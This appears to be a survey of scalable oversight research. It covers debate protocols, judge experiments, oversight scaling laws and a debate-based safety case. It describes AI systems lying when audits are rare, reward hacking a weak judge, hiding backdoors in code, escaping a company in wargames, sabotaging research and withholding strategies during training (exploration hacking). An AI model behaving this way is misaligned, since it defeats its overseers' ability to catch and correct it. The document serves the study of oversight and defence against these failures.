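The rules as written allow at most one question to the human judge, at the end of each run, so 4,700 runs could take 4,700 human judgements. Alice answers 99 subclaims in each of a run's five rounds, or about 2.3 million across all the runs. The designers describe this as a burden on the debaters, and their lower bound counts the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask.

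Bob could do most of the judge's work. If he can predict how the judge would answer, he can hold the 4,700 runs with Alice privately and show the judge only one in which she lied. This doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins every run whatever Bob picks. The judge then answers a single question, but the overseer depends on Bob's honesty and the accuracy of his predictions. An overseer who doesn't want to trust Bob can let a program choose the subclaims and have the judge make all 4,700 judgements. Doubly-efficient debate would also reduce the judge's work to one question, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

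During training, the judge might see only one run of each debate. A model that lied in 50 such debates could have a 95% chance of never losing one, so training would mostly reward lying, as it does when audits are rare.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

No other set of rules can do much better with the same argument. Suppose every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge and an honest Bob work together. They can see the whole tree, question Alice as much as they like and choose each question to the human-judgement oracle in the light of earlier answers. To be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, they still need at least

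(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions to the oracle. With ρ = 4, five rounds and 99% reliability, that is 1,004 questions, against about 4,700 for the protocol.

The proof constructs a lie that the checkers will probably miss. If they ask m questions, there is always a set of final answers that would overturn the conclusion if changed, and the checkers have at most an m/ρ^d chance of examining any of them. A dishonest Alice can lie about those answers and tell the truth about everything else.

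This rules out the original hope that debaters could establish any large argument by exploring a small part of it. Alice could still find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. The proof also assumes that all the final questions are different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. As with the limits on a single AI, a protocol that exploited patterns in human judgement could need fewer questions. The designers consider it implausible that anyone could use the internal structure of human judgement as fully as Shamir's theorem uses that of a computation, but they leave open the possibility that weaker assumptions would help. They also suggest that Bob might be able to exploit limits on Alice's computing power.

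### Do fragile arguments deserve suspicion?

The designers of both protocols think so, at least when the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. If people judge each step correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they have a 37% chance of judging all 99 steps of an argument correctly. An argument that fails if any step is wrong would therefore deserve little trust even if Alice were honest. Scientists apply a similar standard when they combine many studies and check whether leaving one out changes the result.

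Exact proofs are a counterexample. Every step of a proof may be necessary, yet mathematicians can be almost certain of each one. Splitting a proof into halves doesn't help, even though a claim that both halves are correct looks stable, with a ρ of only 2. A proof with 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of halving, and the factors of 2 multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, so finding one bad step takes about as many questions as the proof has steps.

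This hardly matters for proofs written in Lean, because a computer can check every step. It matters more for long, exact arguments that nobody has formalised, such as an argument that a large program has no security hole. Each function may be easy to judge, but one bad function makes the conclusion false. AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, an AI might begin by working out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows, however much evidence it gathers later.

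Rejecting a true claim is often safer than accepting a false one. If Alice can't show that a new system is safe, the developer can wait. But she may also be right that a system is dangerous and have only a long, delicate argument for it. If the protocol requires the overseer to reject such arguments, the overseer would dismiss a true warning.

In a 2025 reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. An overseer could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and called for more experiments with people.

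Barnes saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. Researchers may also find a protocol for recognising when the debaters would easily have found any flaw. A mathematician who reads a false lemma can often see quickly that something is wrong, even in a very long proof. If Bob finds 99% of the flaws in arguments of some kind and never reports one that isn't there, his failure to object multiplies by 100 the odds that such an argument is sound. In the debate about N, however, his failure to name the right interval would be no evidence that N is prime.

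## What overseers have achieved in experiments

In the first debate experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge, a simple classifier, saw only the revealed pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters chose. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters evidently chose informative pixels. But they couldn't fake a pixel, so the experiment hardly tested whether a judge can tell true statements from false ones.

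Later experiments used arguments in ordinary language. Most compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions failed to make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the text from the judge but not from the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges, and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

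Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain therefore came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton gave judges the same information as the debaters in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered the questions themselves. Some of these comparisons also put the single adviser at a disadvantage by making it defend an answer it would not have chosen.

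### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap by hiding nothing from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic said whether it agreed, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The last column shows how many points the critic added to a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

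| Task | Debater (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

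Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is the improvement an overseer needs most. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since it was wider in the second row than in the first. The results depended on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided, and whether the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Those judges also checked the solution far less often after hearing from a critic, and took its objection on trust. Because both conditions were unmet in the same pairings, these five pairings can't show whether either would be enough alone.

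Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Each debate was in effect a single objection that the judge could look into, so the experiment did not test the theory about narrowing a long argument over many rounds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has advisers cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in judge accuracy.

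### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

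| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and in the two voting rows are statistically significant. However, the people in the first row initially scored below 50%, so random second answers would have raised their score to about 50%. Their final score corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The nine-point lead over the single adviser could also be chance. The evidence is stronger when the researchers add the people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, because 61.3% of the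 combined set chose correctly.

A judge who is right 61.3% of the time provides about 0.7 bits of evidence. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, which provides 1.6 bits, but they made up just over a quarter of all judges. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance, and it fell about as much with a single adviser. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so their results are weak evidence about overseers who don't.

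The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief and put them on panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven varied models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier finding that judges who share errors provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent judges.

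Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical panels could challenge the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation they give is that the models may have stuck more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions than to the true ones.

### Training with debate

Debate began as a proposal for training AI systems, but most of these experiments did not train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is given, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it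 also read an objection that the trained model wrote as a critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic got the rest.

When the model was trained with the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic added, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, and accuracy and the judge's reliability held up for much longer. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checker. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

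Without a word limit, the critic's objections grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, a critic raised accuracy but also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to fool, but that letting the solver reply to the objection could make up for this. Extra rounds may therefore help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained debaters. But the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so the trained model was only modestly better at them than its overseer. The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound.

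### Rating overseers and the AIs they oversee

To study larger differences in ability, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each model gets two ratings for each game, one as the overseer (G) and one as the AI trying to evade oversight (H). The overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general rating, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Results from a simple counting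 game followed this pattern.

| Game | The AI's aim | The overseer's aim | Effect of higher general ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among villagers while eliminating them | Identify it and vote it out | Both improve, the overseer faster |
| Debate | Persuade the judge of an assigned answer | Choose the right answer | Only the overseer improves |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Notice the flaw | Both improve, the AI faster |
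| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | Mostly the overseer improves |

In the code game, which looks the most worrying, models with higher general ratings more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice. The debate result in the table comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another dataset, BoolQ, judges with higher ratings did hardly any better than judges with lower ones.

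### Chains of overseers

A person could oversee a slightly more capable AI and, once they trust it, use it to oversee a still more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. For a final AI whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, they reported success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

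Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the fitted lines rather than measuring them in games. They multiplied the chances of success at each link in a chain, using the number of links that works best. The general ratings of the models they tested spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The debate figure also looks better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

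The method is easiest to follow when a point of general rating is worth one point in both roles. Let A be the overseer's advantage against an AI with the same general rating, and D the total gap in general rating. A chain of n equal links then succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal general ratings | One link | Two links | Four links |
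|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Splitting the gap into more links makes each link safer but adds more places where the chain can fail. A chain helps only in games where the overseer already has the advantage, and even then adding links helps only up to a point. If a developer had to repeat a process with a 94% success rate for each new generation of AI, and one failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of never failing would drop below half by the twelfth generation.

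The multiplication assumes that failures at different links are independent. An overseer that had fooled its own overseer might dishonestly approve the next model, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors accumulate. They tested only single links, using models from early 2025 that were prompted to act deceptively. The slopes may be quite different for today's models, or for a model with its own reasons to deceive.

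### Questions beyond the verifier's knowledge

In *Trust but Verify*, a single prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to twelve turns. The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

On GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system reported 77% of the answers as reliable. Of these, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the answers it withheld. From these figures, about 77% of all the answers were right, so acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right only from about 3.4 to 1 to 5.3 to 1, which is 0.65 bits of evidence.

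GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, marked 43% of its answers as reliable. Of those, 97.6% were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest, so acceptance provided about 3.5 bits of evidence that an answer was right. A strict verifier can provide several times as much evidence, but the overseer must check more than half of the answers another way.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between accepted and rejected answers could disappear or even reverse when the prover and verifier were weak. The verifier has to know enough about a subject to see which claim is doubtful and whether the reply settles it. Without that knowledge it can still give confident verdicts, and the overseer can't tell from a single verdict whether the verifier has it. The overseer needs to test the verifier on questions with known answers from each subject to find out where it stops being useful.

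### Judging research proposals

Much research has no list of right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a single researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

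The researchers often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a given preference 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed with strongly confident preferences 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77% for the 92 selected pairs, by comparing each preference with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and chance could explain nearly all of their scores.

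Fable 5 was the only model that consistently improved when it reasoned for longer, going from 48% to 60%. It did better, with 69% agreement, on pairs of proposals written for different research questions. On pairs written for the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Some models' estimates also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals.

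Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both ranked near the top on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the results show little sign that progress on other tasks has carried over to this kind of judgement.

A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure the best achievable judgement. The test also measures only agreement with researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

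Models do much better on questions that experiments can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the compute, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. An overseer could therefore find that an AI is excellent at research with measurable results but still have little evidence that it can choose which research is worth doing.

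### People checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once and could inspect a log of the agent's steps and screenshots. Among runs that did not time out or break down, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass.

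The log was long and repetitive, and participants missed small errors that mattered. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with a summary of what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An overview of the steps can therefore make an answer more convincing without helping people notice that a step went wrong.

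For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the study had only twelve participants, but they are a reason not to judge an oversight tool by how quickly or confidently people use it.

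While the agent was working, the participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result. Such changes can happen in everyday work, but the theorems assume that the same question always has the same right answer, or at least a stable probability of each answer.

### Which assumptions have been tested

The experiments bear on several assumptions behind the guarantees for debates and interactive proofs, though mostly in simple settings.

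| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Arguing for the truth is an advantage | People moved towards the truth in Carro and colleagues' debates, but AI judges did so inconsistently |
| The opponent can find the flaw | Elasky and colleagues saw gains only when the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did |
| The judge carries out the last check properly | Some AI judges took the critic's word, and people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies overlooked visible errors |
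| Training rewards the truth | Kenton and colleagues found this in mathematics once they limited the critic's length |
| A weaker verifier can check each claim | This held on GPQA Diamond in *Trust but Verify* but could fail on harder questions |

None of these experiments used arguments whose flaw neither debater could locate, and none measured how stable an argument was.

These experiments also didn't measure how the judge's effort grows with the size of the task. Most of the debate experiments fixed the amount of reading in advance. Carro and colleagues' judges, for example, read at most 600 words of debate, whatever the question. The user studies timed people to compare interfaces, not tasks of different sizes. Guan and colleagues' rewinding experiment came closest because it varied the size of the computation, but it used a small classifier in place of human judgement, and the prover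 was always honest.

To test directly how a judge's time grows with the length of an argument, researchers could plant one error in arguments of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and record how many minutes judges need to reach the same accuracy at each length. In cross-examination, the number of bits needed to identify the disputed step grows only from 7 to 14 over that range. The judge's time could grow much faster if judges must read more of the earlier steps to understand a step in a longer argument.

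## From checked answers to a trusted system

A check that is reliable enough for one answer may be too weak for ten thousand. Suppose a company relies on an AI for 10,000 answers and will tolerate a 1% chance of accepting any wrong answers. If the risk is one in a million for each answer, the total risk is at most 10,000 times that, or 1%. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances.

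The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the exact total is 0.995%, only slightly below the bound. If all the errors always happened together, the total would be only one in a million, but an overseer can rarely count on that.

The figure of one in a million is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the chance that the check misses the error. If the AI makes random mistakes in 1% of its answers, a check with a false-pass rate of one in 10,000 is enough. An AI that chooses when to err could submit only wrong answers, so the false-pass rate would have to be one in a million.

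### Two prices for reliability

An overseer can try to reach such a low risk by repeating a sound check on every answer, or by testing the AI until it is clear that the AI almost never fails. In the table, each repetition passes a wrong answer at most half the time, whatever the earlier results, as in the test of a matrix product, so the check takes log₂(1/δ) repetitions. The last column applies the rule of three at 95% confidence. The total risk is 1% in every row.

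| Answers | Risk allowed per answer | Checks per answer | Checks in total | Clean test outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 7 | 7 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 1,400 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 20 | 200,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 27 | 27 million | 300 million |

Cutting the allowed risk by a factor of 100 adds about seven checks per answer, but it multiplies the amount of testing the AI needs by 100. The totals are closer than the two formulas suggest, because the overseer repeats the checks for every answer but tests the AI only once.

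A more basic problem is that testing always takes 300 times as many outputs as there are answers to protect, and someone has to judge each output. An overseer who could judge 3 million test outputs could judge all 10,000 real answers instead. Testing is therefore a poor way to keep a batch free of errors, unless the tests come with known answers. It makes more sense when a few errors are acceptable. About 3,000 outputs with no errors support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, which would mean fewer than ten wrong answers in 10,000 on average.

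Repeating a check reduces the risk of error quickly only if each repetition supplies new evidence. Twenty reviewers who share a blind spot can all pass the same wrong answer, and in that case no number of repetitions will reduce the risk to one in a million.

### Errors that someone can undo

The same number of wrong answers may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether anyone can correct them in time. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) considers the case where no single decision matters much. Developers can then focus on average performance. If the AI's tasks change, it may do badly for a while, but developers can keep retraining it on the new tasks, so the total harm from its mistakes stays small.

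*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) puts this in a formula. Let r be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retrainings and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the AI's total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than

r × k × √T

so four times as many decisions cost only about twice as much. If training still leaves a share p of decisions wrong, there is a further loss of up to r × p × T, which more retraining of the same kind doesn't remove. Christiano compares the argument to guarantees that researchers can prove for simple learning problems, and says that for neural networks they usually can't prove much.

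Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control* considers harm that builds up over many actions. In principle, an overseer could retrain the AI by reviewing a small random sample of its actions afterwards and using the ratings as rewards. If the overseer reviews 1% of actions and recognises half of the bad ones, the AI takes 200 bad actions on average before the overseer catches one. That number is the same whether the AI misbehaves daily or once a month. Sampling afterwards therefore suits work where a few hundred bad actions, such as clumsy replies to customers, would be tolerable.

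If a single action could do irreversible harm, the overseer has to check it before it takes effect. Formal proof is the best method where someone can specify exactly what the action must do. Where the answer depends on human judgement, the overseer can use a debate or an interactive proof on that action, and repeat it if repeating it adds information. The overseer can still use random samples and sequential tests to reject an unreliable AI beforehand, and audits may deter an AI that responds to incentives, but none of these stops a particular bad action.

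Making actions reversible can save more work than improving the checks. A backup lets someone undo a deletion, and a delay on payments gives them time to cancel a fraudulent one. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 actions remain irreversible. Each can then carry a risk of one in 5,000, which takes 13 checks. The total is 650 checks instead of 200,000.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out why a system is safe to use in a particular setting and backs each claim with evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an agent that is slightly more capable than people and does AI research inside a company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting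 false results.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that efficient players can reach equilibrium, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Nobody has a reliable way to get the evidence about avoided strategies |
| An agent that plays well is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an examination of every possible argument, and trials showing that human judges have little systematic bias | Arguments have to be stable, and bias is hard to measure where nobody knows the answers |
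| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Continued training, with updates frequent enough to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting | Retraining comes too late if a single error is disastrous |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation that the agent can't take that many | The agent may find subtler forms of sabotage or coordinate between runs |

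The evidence about avoided strategies matters because a model could decline to try an argument that would win, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They propose, among other things, freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it was probably not holding back.

The evidence for the second claim also has to cover how training uses the human judges' verdicts. A model usually predicts those verdicts, so the developer has to show that both the judges and the predictions are accurate. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, and the agent may learn to exploit them. The more recent protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* would strengthen this part of the case because its guarantee covers each question separately, but it still requires stable arguments.

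An error rate measured in training may not carry over to real use. The tasks may change, and an agent that behaved well only because it was in training may misbehave once it believes training is over. The sketch deals with both problems by never ending the training. Every answer and action in the datacentre goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward. The error rate can rise between updates, which is acceptable only because of the fourth claim, that a few errors can't do much harm.

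The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the agent trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company also loses some good research this way, because a true paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each debate has only about a 60% chance of passing all of them when there are ten.

The calculation for the fourth claim needs more than an average error rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run, an average of 0.1% of them (ten per run) are bad, and it needs 50 bad actions in one run to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is practically zero. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would have the same average. If the developer knows only the average, the guaranteed limit on the chance of sabotage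 is 20% per run. Lowering that limit to 1% would require an error rate of one in 20,000, or evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors in one run.

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. The third and fourth claims also fail in settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, which probably include the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems. The researchers suggest generating many candidate actions and applying the debates and retraining to them before the agent acts. This would help with the third claim, but they expect it to fix the fourth only partly.

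### Does human effort have to grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that people who work with AI can't escape effort proportional to the size of the task. In Liang's model, a task consists of E decisions. A share ν of them is novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends time verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into parts. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, the total is

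H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d stand for verification, correction and division. A better AI reduces the numbers in brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In simulations where 30% of the decisions were novel, human effort fell from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision when Liang made the agent more capable, and it stayed proportional to E.

Liang describes the formula as essentially bookkeeping, since it adds four terms that each grow with E by assumption. The simulations rest on the same assumption, so they can't test it. Liang also cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, but the trial used tools from early 2025 and measured speed, not how effort changes with the size of a task.

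The results for debate look very different. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge can settle a claim about a circuit by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the circuit's size. Both results follow from their assumptions, several of which differ.

The debate theorem applies to a fixed question that both debaters and the judge already know. Liang also takes into account the work of deciding what the question is. For example, someone can easily tell an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year, but may then object to a proposed app because it is legally doubtful or will collapse after six months. Each objection settles something the instruction left open, which no proof could have done.

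The two models also differ in who searches for errors. Liang assumes that a person has to inspect a fixed share of the output, while in a debate the opponent inspects all of it. A debate also ends once it has exposed one error, because one is enough to reject a claim. Someone who wants a working product needs every error fixed, and Liang's model includes that effort.

Liang says that human effort is either proportional to the task or constant, unless one of the model's assumptions fails. An AI that learns during the task may be an exception. If the share of novel decisions fell as 1/t after t decisions, the effort of specifying them would grow only logarithmically with E.

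For verification, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives another exception. Suppose an argument divides each claim into 99 subclaims, with a ρ of 4 at every step, and ends in N questions that people could answer. The number of human judgements needed to check it then grows roughly as N^0.30, so doubling N adds about 23%. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 99 and the number grows in proportion to N, as in Liang's model. If an honest opponent can search the whole argument and find the flaw, one judgement is enough.

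Liang's argument is therefore strongest for the effort of specifying what people want. A company with 1,000 new policy questions still has to settle them, even with a better proof system. Liang's argument is weaker for verification, where effort may grow much more slowly if the AI's argument is stable or an opponent can find its flaws.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An overseer with several kinds of task has to decide where human attention does the most good. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a company that uses cheap AI predictions to estimate many averages, such as the answers to survey questions, and pays people for a limited number of correct labels. The best number of labels for a task is proportional to

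√(w × A/c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a label and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. In a real survey of 68 questions, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. With equal importance and cost, the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest.

The company doesn't know A at the start. Ye and colleagues estimate it from the labels as they arrive, and assign the next label to the task where it could reduce the error most for its cost. They favor tasks with few labels so far, because A for those tasks may be higher than estimated. The method matched the accuracy of dividing labels equally among tasks while using up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in the real survey. The saving is small when the tasks are similar.

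Checking effort should be divided differently when the checks are sound. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be wrong, and each check halves the chance that a wrong answer gets through. If an error in the first would do 1,000 times as much damage as an error in the second, the best plan gives the first ten more checks, because ten halvings divide the risk by about 1,000. The square-root rule would give a task that is 1,000 times as important about 32 times as many labels. Neither rule accounts for an AI that adapts to being audited, so every task also needs some chance of being reviewed.

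Even the best division fails if there is far too much to review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the amount of review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito designed this theoretical model for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own AI can slow the AI down as well as add reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers may have to rush. Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners with less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

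### Rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers also become less reliable as errors become rarer. In visual search experiments, people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

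Reviewers' tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare reduces the benefit of a better AI. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 50% to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 40%. The share of outputs with an undetected error then falls from 5% to 0.4%, which is a factor of about 12, although the AI's error rate fell by a factor of 50. The figures may not carry over from searching images to reviewing code or research, but an overseer who tested reviewers on mostly faulty outputs would probably overestimate how well they catch rare errors.

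Researchers give different explanations for why people miss rare targets. According to Caruso and colleagues, studies consistently find that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects changes little. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people got feedback after each trial on whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare.

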